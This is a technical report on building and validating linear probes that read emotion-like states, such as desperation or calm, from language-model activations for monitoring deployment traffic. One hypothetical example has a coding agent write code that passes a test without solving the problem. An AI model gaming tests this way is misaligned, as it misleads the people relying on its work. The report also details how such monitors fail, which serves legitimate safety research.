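# Measuring emotion-like internal states in language models with linear probes on deployment traffic

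## What a linear probe reads, and three meanings of "emotion-like state"

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and chatbots and coding agents work by running one repeatedly. As it runs, the model computes many numbers that never appear in its output. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to emotion concepts such as desperation or calm. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns the internal numbers into one score for how strongly a pattern is present. Researchers can test a probe on short texts written for the purpose, but a developer who wants to monitor a released model has to run it on deployment traffic, the conversations and agent sessions of real users. Most of these exchanges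 are unemotional and nobody has labelled the model's state, so the developer also needs a way to judge whether the scores can be trusted there.

### Tokens, layers and activations

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of similar blocks, or layers. In each block, an attention step brings in information only from the token itself and the tokens before it. A feed-forward step then transforms the result for each token separately. Some models have 30 blocks or fewer and others 80 or more, according to Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 blocks, and its vectors are 8,192 numbers long.

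Each part of a block takes the current vector as input and adds its output back to that vector. A token's vector at any depth is therefore a running sum of all earlier contributions, called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. The sum starts as a stored vector for the token plus information about the token's position, and after the last layer the model converts it into a prediction of the next token. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens in an 80-layer model produces 80,000 activations from the residual stream alone.

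A probe usually reads one layer, often near the middle of the model. Early layers tend to carry low-level features of the text, and later layers more abstract content. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which presents software for running probes on live models, describes the residual stream as the standard place to attach a probe.

### The probe as a weighted sum

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

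where h is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying each number in h by the weight in the same place and adding up the products. With three numbers instead of thousands, take h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = −1. The products are 1, 1 and 1, and the score is 2.

The vector w is a direction in the space of possible activations. The score rises as h moves in that direction and doesn't change when h moves at right angles to it. An emotion vector is the direction associated with one emotion word, and the emotion probe's reading is the projection of an activation onto it. Some researchers divide the score by the length of w, and others also divide by the length of h, which gives the cosine similarity, so a reading of 0.3 in one paper may not be comparable to a reading of 0.3 in another.

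The two usual ways to get w both start from example texts with and without the concept. The simpler one is the difference of class means, which subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) points out that when the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair share. With several emotions there is no single negative class. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) takes the average for one emotion and subtracts the mean of the averages for the other seven. The resulting sadness direction points towards sadness from the other emotions, not from neutral text, so a reading of zero need not mean that a text is unemotional.

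The other way is logistic regression, which converts each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two classes, whereas logistic regression uses every training example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that logistic regression can therefore separate the classes better when their centres are a poor guide. But the direction that best separates the examples may not be the direction of the concept. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, argues that this can happen even without a confounding feature.

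A difference of means also doesn't give a value for b. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) fits b afterwards with logistic regression. Without that step, the reading has no natural cut-off, so someone has to choose one.

### From token scores to one score per conversation

The probe scores every token, but an alarm usually concerns a whole conversation, so the scores must be combined. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes the common ways to do this, which are to take the mean, the maximum, or only the last token's score.

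Suppose that in a conversation of 1,000 tokens, a passage of 20 tokens scores 5 per token and every other token, including the last, scores 0. The mean is 0.1, the maximum is 5 and the last-token score is 0. The mean dilutes a brief signal because it weights all tokens equally. The maximum catches the brief signal, but a single stray token can make it high, and it can't fall as the conversation grows longer. The last token can attend to everything before it, so its activation may contain a summary of the whole conversation, but how much of a short emotional passage survives in that summary has to be tested. A compromise is to average over a sliding window and keep the highest average. With a window of 40 tokens, the example scores 2.5.

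### Thresholds and error rates

A developer turns a score into an alarm by setting a threshold and flagging any case at or above it. The invented counts below are for 10,000 conversations, 100 of which have the target state.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target state present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Target state absent | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

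The base rate is the share of traffic with the target state, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The true-positive rate is the share of target-state cases that the probe flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the target state, here 80 of 278, or about 29%, so about seven in ten flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 2%.

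Precision changes with the base rate even if the true-positive and false-positive rates do not. If half of the 10,000 conversations had the target state and both rates stayed the same, the probe would flag 4,000 conversations correctly and 100 wrongly, and precision would be almost 98%. Researchers often balance their test sets. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, make each of theirs half positive and half negative, which is sensible for comparing probes but makes precision on the test set a poor guide to precision on real traffic.

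Raising the threshold can lower the true-positive and false-positive rates but cannot raise either. To compare probes without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and it cannot show where to set the threshold.

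### What the target could be

All of these rates assume that someone can tell which conversations have the target state. This is hard for emotion-like states because the term can mean at least three different things.

"Emotion-like state" can refer to an emotion concept present in the text that the model is processing. Suppose a user asks for a Spanish translation of a letter from a man about to lose his house. The letter is full of desperation, and a model that translates it well probably has to represent that desperation somewhere. A high desperation reading on the letter's tokens is correct in this sense, even if translating the letter is routine for the model.

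"Emotion-like state" can also mean a functional emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues use this term for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on humans under the influence of an emotion and caused by the model's own representation of that emotion concept. For example, a coding agent might fail the same test ten times and then write code that passes the test without solving the problem. This counts as a functional emotion if an active representation of desperation helped to produce the shortcut, but not if the agent would have taken the shortcut anyway and the probe reading was high only because a frustrated programmer had left comments in the file.

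People may also mean a lasting mood that the model carries through a conversation, or a felt experience of some kind. A system could store a mood-like variable for hours without feeling anything. Researchers can study persistence by taking probe readings at many tokens, but these readings do not show whether the model feels anything, because the training labels describe emotions in texts, not what the model felt. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience, and Khan and colleagues use "emotion vector" only for a direction associated with labelled emotional content. This report covers emotion concepts in text and functional emotions, and leaves open whether models feel anything.

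The choice between those two targets changes the count of true and false positives, because the letter in the translation example is a true positive for an emotion concept in the text but a false positive for a functional emotion.

### How deployment traffic differs from test prompts

Test examples for probes are often very short. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data, the median number of tokens that the probe scores is six for deception and 58 for high-stakes situations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of probes for detecting cyberattack requests, includes test prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens. Those prompts are synthetic, made by attaching whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests, but they approach the longest input a user could submit. A probe may have to use a single threshold for all these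 lengths.

Most real conversations are short, but a few are long. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) examines 587,568 conversations between programmers and language models. Of these, 81% consist of one prompt and one response, and 3% have ten or more exchanges. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 conversations from five chatbot platforms, averages 4.62 turns per conversation. It covers 95 languages, with English at 61.8% and Japanese at 18.0%, so a probe built only from English examples would process a lot of text unlike its training data.

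The content also differs. In an agent session, much of the text can be code, error logs and tool output that neither the user nor the model wrote. In role-play, the model writes lines for a character who may be grieving or furious, and it is not obvious whether the character's emotion should count. Emotion-like states are also likely to be rare. Kramár and colleagues face the same problem with attacks. When choosing a threshold, they weight false alarms on ordinary benign requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

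The main thing deployment traffic lacks is labels. McKenzie and colleagues got theirs by prompting GPT-4o, as an LLM judge, to rate the stakes of each example from 1 to 10. They discarded examples with middling scores or low confidence, then checked some of the remaining labels by hand. A deployed probe has to score the middling cases too. And a judge given only the transcript may rate the emotion in the text fairly well, but it has no access to what caused the model's behaviour.

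Public chat datasets fill only part of the gap. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026) reports that WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M hold about a million conversations each. They contain text but not activations, so a researcher has to run the text through a model to get readings. The replies in WildChat came from OpenAI's models, so any other model would be processing replies that another model wrote. That is acceptable for studying emotion concepts in text, but much weaker for studying functional emotions, which concern the model's own behaviour.

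### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same reading for the same case. This is hard to check with people, because a person who takes a test twice remembers the first attempt. A model can process the same text twice from an identical start, so repeatability in this narrow sense should be very easy to achieve.

Even getting the same reading for the same conversation takes care in production. Serving software processes tokens from many users in one batch and may store the residual stream in an unexpected form. Khatri reports that in vLLM, a widely used serving engine, the obvious way to capture activations from Llama-family models returns the output of the feed-forward step instead of the residual stream. The same conversation would then get different readings in the laboratory and in deployment. Khatri's own software discards the oldest waiting activations by default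 when a monitoring probe falls behind, so a conversation's mean score could depend on how busy the server was. A stricter standard of reliability requires the reading to remain stable under changes that should not matter, such as a paraphrase, a different prompt format or a fresh set of training examples for the probe.

Validity is the degree to which the reading tracks the target. Measurement theorists call it construct validity when the target cannot be observed directly, as with an emotion-like state. A probe that in effect counted exclamation marks would be perfectly reliable but invalid as a measure of excitement, because it would measure punctuation. It might still reach a high AUROC on a test set where the excited texts contained more exclamation marks.

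The evidence needed to validate a probe depends on what it is meant to measure. For an emotion concept in the text, the probe's reading should follow the emotion when wording, topic and language change, and should stay low when only surface features are present. For a functional emotion, researchers also need evidence that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a plain probe identifies only what information can be decoded from the activations, and Khan and colleagues note that a model may encode information about an emotion without using it for the prediction at hand. Testing for use requires an intervention, usually steering, in which researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, and see how the behaviour changes.

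## How emotion probes are built and tested on written stimuli

Researchers usually start building an emotion probe with a method that Sofroniew and colleagues published in April 2026. It needs no labelled conversations because a language model writes the training examples on request. Other researchers have since repeated the method on open models, which helps to show how much a probe's reading depends on the model being probed and how much on the method.

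### From stories to an emotion vector

The method starts with 171 English words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories in which a character feels one of these emotions. It wrote twelve stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion and 205,200 in total. The prompt prohibited the emotion word itself, so each story had to convey the emotion through what the character does, notices and says. Every emotion has the same 100 topics, so topic differences should largely cancel in the subtraction that follows.

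The same model then processes the stories. For a story of T tokens, Sofroniew and colleagues average the activations at one layer from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent:

a = [h(50) + h(51) + … + h(T)] / (T − 49)

Averaging these story vectors over the 1,200 stories for an emotion e gives its mean, m(e). They then subtract the mean over all 171 emotions:

v(e) = m(e) − [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(171)] / 171

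This is a difference of means that compares each emotion with the whole set, so the zero point of the scale is the average of a word list. That list leans negative. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the recipe on Google's open model Gemma 2 27B and found 93 of the 171 emotions on the unpleasant side of the model's main axis. Human ratings of the words predict at least as strong a tilt, so the tilt comes from the list, not the model. A list with more cheerful words would give different readings for the same text.

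### Removing what varies in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could move the readings from these raw vectors. Their remedy uses a set of emotionally neutral transcripts. They run these through the model and compute the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, in descending order and at right angles to each other. They keep the first K components, just enough to explain 50% of the variance, and remove them from every emotion vector:

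v′(e) = v(e) − [v(e)·p(1)] p(1) − … − [v(e)·p(K)] p(K)

Here p(1) to p(K) are the components, each of length 1. The reading for an activation h is its projection onto the cleaned vector:

reading = v′(e)·h / |v′(e)|

where |v′(e)| is the vector's length.

A three-dimensional example shows why neutral components are removed from emotion vectors. Suppose the emotion vector is v = (3, 4, 0), the only neutral component is p = (0, 1, 0), and a text's activation is h = (2, 5, 1). The length of v is 5 and v·h is 6 + 20 = 26, so the raw reading is 5.2. The second coordinate, which also varies in neutral text, contributes 4 of that. Removing the neutral component from v leaves v′ = (3, 0, 0), and the reading falls to 6/3 = 2. A second text with activation (2, 0, 1) differs only in the neutral coordinate. Its raw reading is 1.2, but its cleaned reading is also 2.

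How much the step helps depends on the model. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it smoothed some token-to-token jumps, but that their qualitative findings hold without it. In Gemma 2 27B, it removed 18% of the raw vectors' variance and improved agreement with human ratings only slightly. It made a large difference in two small Qwen2.5 models, where Khan and colleagues tested how well their eight emotion directions ranked held-out comments. Cleaning raised the mean AUROC from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger. At the layers they selected, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text, so it probably dominated the raw readings, much as the second coordinate does in the toy example.

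The cleaning can only remove variation that appears in the neutral set. Hollowell's neutral set was 500 short dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. Code, error logs and tool output probably vary in other ways, so a developer who expects agent sessions would have reason to include them too.

### Scenarios and dosages

To test the probes, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve short user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In the message for "desperate", the user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. They took the reading at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Readings there predict the tone of the reply better than readings on the user's message do. The probes responded strongly to the messages written for their emotions.

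The test is fairly easy. The guilt scenario never contains the word "guilty", but the user does say "I feel terrible". All twelve messages also express an emotion, so the test only measures whether the probes can identify which emotion is present. Most of the time, a monitor has to decide whether there is any emotion at all.

Hollowell tried a similar test on Gemma 2 27B, but the intended emotion didn't have the highest reading in any of the twelve scenarios, because the probes had very different baselines. After Hollowell subtracted each probe's average across the scenarios, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 in all twelve. Hollowell chose this scoring rule after the first test failed, and so treats the result as only suggestive. The failure doesn't contradict the result on Claude, since Gemma 2 27B is a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant,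 and Hollowell took the readings at the end of the user's message. It does suggest that a score of 3 for "desperate" may mean something quite different from a score of 3 for "calm", and that each probe needs its own baseline.

A second test holds the wording almost constant. In one template, a user has just taken X milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, and X ranges from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion readings change with the dose. In a related prompt, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for more. Early layers show no clear difference between the doses, but in late layers the "terrified" reading is higher for 8,000.

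The templates are better evidence than the scenarios that the probe follows meaning. A probe that responded only to emotional vocabulary would give the same reading at every dose, and the second prompt's vocabulary is cheerful throughout. But a few templates can show only that the probe is able to follow meaning, not how often it does.

### Reading the highest-scoring passages

Sofroniew and colleagues also ran the vectors over large public collections of documents and chats, and confirmed that high-scoring text illustrated the matching emotion. Reading high-scoring text is a good way to learn what triggers a probe, but it gives no error rate. If a probe scores a million passages and the top 50 are all about desperation, its precision is excellent at a threshold that flags only those 50. A researcher who reads them still doesn't know how many desperate passages scored too low to be included,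 or how many calm ones a threshold low enough to be useful would flag.

Even the text that activates a vector most strongly can seem unrelated to its emotion. Hollowell ran 47,274 documents, about 25 million tokens, and recorded the token on which each of the 171 vectors peaked. For 90 of them, it was a number, a punctuation mark, white space or a function word. Eight of the ten joy vectors peaked on the same token, the digit in a placeholder like "NAME_1", which replaces a person's name in an anonymised chat dataset. Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and one passage that scored high on both came from a patent for a combustion engine.

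Hollowell nevertheless judges that the vectors generally find emotional passages, but that the token with the highest activation is misleading. The emotion vectors peaked on such empty tokens about 52% of the time, compared with 66% for random directions. If the same holds in other models, that is a reason not to score a conversation by its maximum token, because these peaks would determine whether it is flagged. Averaging over a window should be safer.

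Hollowell also measured how far each vector's average reading on its own stories was above its average on natural text. The median gap was 2.08 standard deviations of the natural-text readings, and the smallest was 1.01. If the natural-text readings were normally distributed, a threshold at the average story reading would flag about 2% of natural text for the emotion with the median gap and 16% for the one with the smallest. Some of the flagged text would be emotional, so these are not false-positive rates. Measuring the gap on the same stories that produced the vectors inflates it. The gaps were smallest for general distress, such as "troubled", "upset" and "hurt", which presumably matters more for welfare or safety monitoring than "playful", the emotion with the widest gap.

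### The geometry of the vectors

Another test checks whether the vectors relate to each other in sensible ways, without using individual texts. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or activated they are). Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of the 171 emotion vectors and compared each emotion's position with human ratings, which were available for 45 of the words. The first component correlated with valence at r = 0.81 and the second with arousal at r = 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none.

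The researchers call this a sanity check and were not surprised by it, since they expected much simpler methods to show a similar structure. Hollowell's results support that expectation. Hollowell built emotion vectors for Gemma 2 27B using only the stored token vectors that the model looks up before any layer runs. These already correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The correlation with arousal ratings rose from 0.18 to 0.67 between the same two points, so most of it comes from the layers.

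A story's vocabulary is also often enough to identify its emotion. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a follow-up study of six Gemma 2 models, split the 100 topics into two halves and used only the words in the stories to match each emotion in one half to its counterpart in the other. This succeeded for about 88% of the 171 emotions, and removing the emotion words made no difference. Evidently, a story about desperation can be recognized from its other words even when the word "desperate" is banned. A probe could therefore learn vocabulary from the training stories and still produce vectors with good geometry. Even if that geometry were perfect, the probe could still misread a particular conversation.

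### Repeating the recipe on open models

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested the recipe on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion and then read both models' stories, so the researchers could vary the author and the reader separately. The table shows how strongly the first component correlates with human valence ratings and the second with arousal ratings. The two-thirds column uses Sofroniew and colleagues' rule of thumb for choosing a layer.

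| Model tested | Author of the stories | Valence, best layer | Valence, two-thirds depth | Arousal, best layer |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

At their best layers, both models come close to or exceed Claude's 0.81, so the valence axis is not unique to Claude. These values are somewhat inflated, however, because each is the best of 31 or 40 layers. Both models do about twice as well on arousal with Gemma's stories, so the difference isn't simply due to each model doing best on its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues to intensity, but they have not checked.

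The layer matters even more. In Gemma-4-E4B, with its own stories, the valence correlation is 0.83 at layer 16 and 0.14 at layer 17. Someone following the two-thirds rule would have concluded that the model barely represents valence. The valence information seems to remain, since the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors stays similar from layer to layer, but the first component probably captures some other difference between the stories. The valence axis also points in different directions at different layers. In Apertus-8B, with its own stories, the cosine similarity between the axes at two different layers never exceeds 0.49 in absolute value, so the axis at one layer is a poor estimate of the axis at another. With only nine stories per emotion, some of this instability may be noise.

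Hollowell's replication on Gemma 2 27B used 1,200 stories per emotion, all newly written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and is much closer to the original. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. Arousal's correlation with the second component was −0.41 at layer 26 and became reliably positive only from layer 27. The arousal result also depended on the word list. When random subsets of 27 emotions replaced the full 171, arousal no longer aligned with the second component about two times in three.

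In the follow-up, valence held up across all six models, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.78, while arousal ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. Moving the probe by one layer can change the arousal correlation substantially. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and two-thirds of 26 is 17.33. In the base model, the arousal correlation is 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18, so the choice of whether to round up or down accounts for almost all of the apparent difference between the 2-billion and 27-billion base models.

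The second and third components of Gemma 2 27B's vectors explain similar amounts of variance, so small changes can swap or mix them, but together they track arousal at 0.75. The pairwise similarities among the 171 vectors are nearly identical across the six models, but the single number for arousal is fragile. This matters for monitoring because desperation and resignation are both unpleasant and differ largely in arousal, so a probe that has to tell them apart relies on the part of the structure that reproduces less well.

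### What has to stay fixed

An emotion reading is specific to one combination of model, story corpus and layer. If a developer rebuilds the vectors from new stories or moves to a neighbouring layer, they cannot assume the old threshold is still valid, even if the geometry looks the same.

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) traces disagreements between sets of emotion vectors to the extraction method, the settings within that method and the numerical precision of the model's arithmetic. The relative sizes of these effects differ between models, so a single correlation between two studies' vectors can't be interpreted safely. The precision effect appeared in a comparison where some models ran with 8-bit numbers and others with 16-bit numbers. Hollowell found almost no difference between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic in Gemma 2 27B, so the risk seems to lie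 with heavily compressed models, which companies often use to make serving cheaper.

### Tests with labelled text

None of the tests on story-based vectors so far gives the share of texts a probe classifies correctly. Studies that start from labelled utterances come closer. Khan and colleagues built emotion directions from 7,417 human-written Reddit comments in the public GoEmotions dataset, and also tested whether removing emotion directions hurts sentiment classification. At the layers they selected, the cleaned directions reached an AUROC of 0.876 in the smaller model and 0.896 in the larger, averaged over seven emotions. They used the same comments to help choose the layers, so these figures are slightly optimistic. The larger limitation is that the negative examples were all emotional too, so a probe that separates sadness from anger may still respond to unemotional text such as a bug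 report.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes on about 400,000 utterances, each labeled as neutral or as one of six emotions. Accuracy ranged from 72% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 81% in the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 14% for guessing. Their probes are small two-layer networks, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum cannot, so a linear probe might do worse. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, labeled the texts and also rewrote or invented many of them. The test set was balanced, so only one text in seven was neutral, whereas in deployment traffic neutral text makes up most of what a probe should leave unflagged.

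## Whose emotion the probe reads, and for how long

Each labelled utterance in those last tests had a single writer. A conversation has at least two, and their emotions often differ, as when an angry customer gets a calm reply, which is usually what happens. If the "angry" reading is high in that exchange, a developer needs to know whether it reflects the customer's message or the reply, and whether it still applies ten messages later.

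### The end of the user's message and the start of the reply

In most of the scenarios that Sofroniew and colleagues tried first, the user's emotion resembles the tone of a fitting reply, so a high reading could reflect either. They therefore wrote eight messages in which the two should differ. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. In another, the user complains that the model's last answer was a waste of time. They took readings at the full stop near the end of the user's message and again at the colon just before the reply. The two sets correlated at only r = 0.11. The "loving" reading rose substantially at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user's mood.

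They then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. Readings at the colon correlated with this average at 0.87, and readings at the user's full stop at 0.59. The readings at the colon therefore seem to reflect the tone of the reply the model is about to write, not just the tone of the user's message.

Eight prompts is a small sample. The same probes read both the colon and the reply, so the 0.87 measures agreement between two probe readings a few tokens apart, not agreement with a human reader. If the correlation pools all the emotions, constant differences between probes also raise it. A "loving" probe that reads high at every colon and in every reply would add to the correlation even if its readings at the colon didn't predict which replies would be warmest. The three figures are also hard to reconcile. If they all came from the same readings,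 the full stop and the colon together would predict the reply almost perfectly, so the 0.11 probably comes from a different selection of readings. The finding that the colon predicts the reply better than the full stop does is more credible than the exact values.

Work on open models also finds that the user's emotion and the reply's emotion are only partly separate. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the match with the user's emotion fell between the message and the response in 77% of examples, with the largest shifts for "angry" and "furious". But Zhang and Zhong found that the emotion of an opening message stays detectable for hundreds of tokens. Their probes for the user's emotion also performed better when the input included the markers that open the assistant's turn. So the activation just before a reply can contain both emotions, and which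 one a probe reads there depends on the probe's direction.

A reading on the user's words doesn't always describe the user's emotion. In the painkiller prompt, the user feels great after taking a dangerous dose, yet the "terrified" reading is already higher on the user's own tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to the model's assessment of the situation.

### Negation and names

The layer also affects whose emotion a probe picks up. In one experiment, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, and the same sentence about an anniversary party follows in both versions. In early layers, the probe readings for the two versions differ mainly at the word "hard" or "good". In late layers, they still differ during the party sentence, and the gap in the "happy" reading is pronounced at the colon.

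Negation follows a similar pattern. In early layers, the emotion word gets a similar positive reading whether the user is "feeling" or "not feeling" the emotion. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version drops to near zero. A monitor that reads an early layer could therefore flag anger when a user writes that they are not angry.

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both again. When the text refers back to a calm friend as "her", the "calm" reading is low in early layers and rises in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stays low. The model apparently retrieves a person's emotion when that person comes up again. This is useful for predicting text, but a high reading on the Assistant's tokens can therefore reflect the emotion of someone the Assistant is only talking about.

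### Present speaker and other speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the Assistant's emotions in a special way. They had the model write dialogues between a person and an AI, each randomly assigned an emotion, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. For each emotion, they then computed four directions, one for each combination of whose turn the activations came from and whose emotion was used as the label.

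| Activations from | Label: human's emotion | Label: Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Human's turn | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's turn | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker directions are very similar to each other, and so are the two other-speaker directions. A present-speaker direction and an other-speaker direction for the same emotion are nearly orthogonal. The pattern held when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names. The model seems to use one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, whichever characters they are. The researchers found no direction specific to the Assistant, though they cannot rule one out.

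The story-based vectors lie closer to the present-speaker directions, so a monitor that applies them to the Assistant's tokens should respond less to the user's anger than to anger in the reply. But the separation is incomplete, because the other-speaker directions seem to include a reaction to the other person. The direction for "the other speaker is angry" has a cosine similarity of 0.34 with the present speaker's "guilty" direction and 0.36 with "sorry". Moving an activation 10 units along that "angry" direction would raise the present-speaker "guilty" reading by 3.4, so an angry user could raise the guilt score on a routine apology.

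The story-based vectors are also an imperfect substitute for present-speaker vectors. Across 6,300 transcripts of Claude's behaviour, readings from the two sets correlate at 0.65 on average. On the short emotional scenarios, the two sets agreed much less for "calm" and "loving" than for most emotions. This is a problem because "calm" is an obvious emotion to monitor.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a comparable arrangement in the open model Qwen3-32B. They gave it descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained a probe to recover every character's trait from later tokens. The trait of the character being described and the trait of the previous character occupied largely separate directions. When user and assistant took turns describing characters, no direction was permanently tied to either role, even when they described themselves. The model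 also didn't use everything the probe could decode. To answer whether anyone in the story was tall, it relied on the tokens that described the tall character, even though the next character's tokens also contained the answer.

The main evidence for a more self-specific direction concerns pain. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a pain direction that gave higher readings when harm was aimed at the model than when a user was suffering, in all 25 open models tested. A retest in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) supports this result in some early and middle layers, most clearly in Qwen2.5-32B, but contradicts it in late layers. Even where the result holds, the direction may not be specific to the Assistant. A direction that represents harm to whoever speaks next would give the same pattern. A dialogue that aimed the same harm at another character could distinguish the two explanations.

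### The search for a lasting state

All of these directions follow the emotion relevant to the current passage. A mood would last longer, as when someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a probe that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the words did not express it. They generated scenarios that open with a description of how a character feels, and varied what the character then says. They trained a logistic regression on all the conditions together to pick the right emotion out of 15, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.067. They held out 10% of the data for testing.

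| What the character does after the opening description | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story that shows a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.826 |

On these numbers alone, the probe looks successful. It scores 0.760 on characters who conceal their feelings, and its worst result is almost six times chance.

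Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents. The readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training data.

The dataset has several such quirks. The opening description states the emotion outright, so the probe may detect what attention carries forward from that sentence. In four of the five conditions, a model also wrote the description and the character's lines together, so the wording may differ between a secretly furious character and a secretly sad one, even though the model was told to give no hint. The fifth, the neutral-topic condition, attached new descriptions to unemotional dialogues, and accuracy there falls to 0.386. The probe also does better when a character discusses someone else's feelings than when the character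 expresses their own, which is odd for a measure of emotion.

Testing on held-out data can't expose these problems. The held-out examples came from the same prompts as the training examples, so a shortcut that works on one set works on the other. High held-out accuracy shows that what the probe learned generalises to new examples of the same kind. It doesn't establish construct validity, which here means that the probe measures a lasting emotion.

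The natural-document test isn't decisive either. A probe for unexpressed emotion should respond to some passages that look calm, so responding to them doesn't prove that it failed. But nothing in the natural text showed that it worked. If the probe raised an alarm on a calm-looking conversation, a developer couldn't tell whether the score reflected a hidden emotion or meant nothing.

In a related experiment, a probe trained on labels for what a character really felt learned a way of talking instead. Sofroniew and colleagues generated 100 dialogues for each of the 210 ordered pairs of a real and a displayed emotion, then computed directions for the real one. The resulting "anger" direction responded to people saying "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in situations where anger would be natural. It was active in the Assistant's calm replies to insults but not when users reported an injustice, where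 the Assistant does not suppress the negative tone of its reply. The researchers concluded that they had found emotion deflection, in which a speaker does not show an emotion that the situation implies, rather than a private state.

### Recall instead of persistence

Transformers have less need for a persistent mood than brains do. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors called keys and values in a cache. At later tokens, attention uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter and the values to get information from them. A model can therefore retrieve an eviction notice from 3,000 tokens back when a reply needs it, without representing desperation at every token in between. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that an Assistant that seems consistently worried may be activating similar emotion concepts again at each step. They add that their probes may have missed a persistent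 state, which could be nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values.

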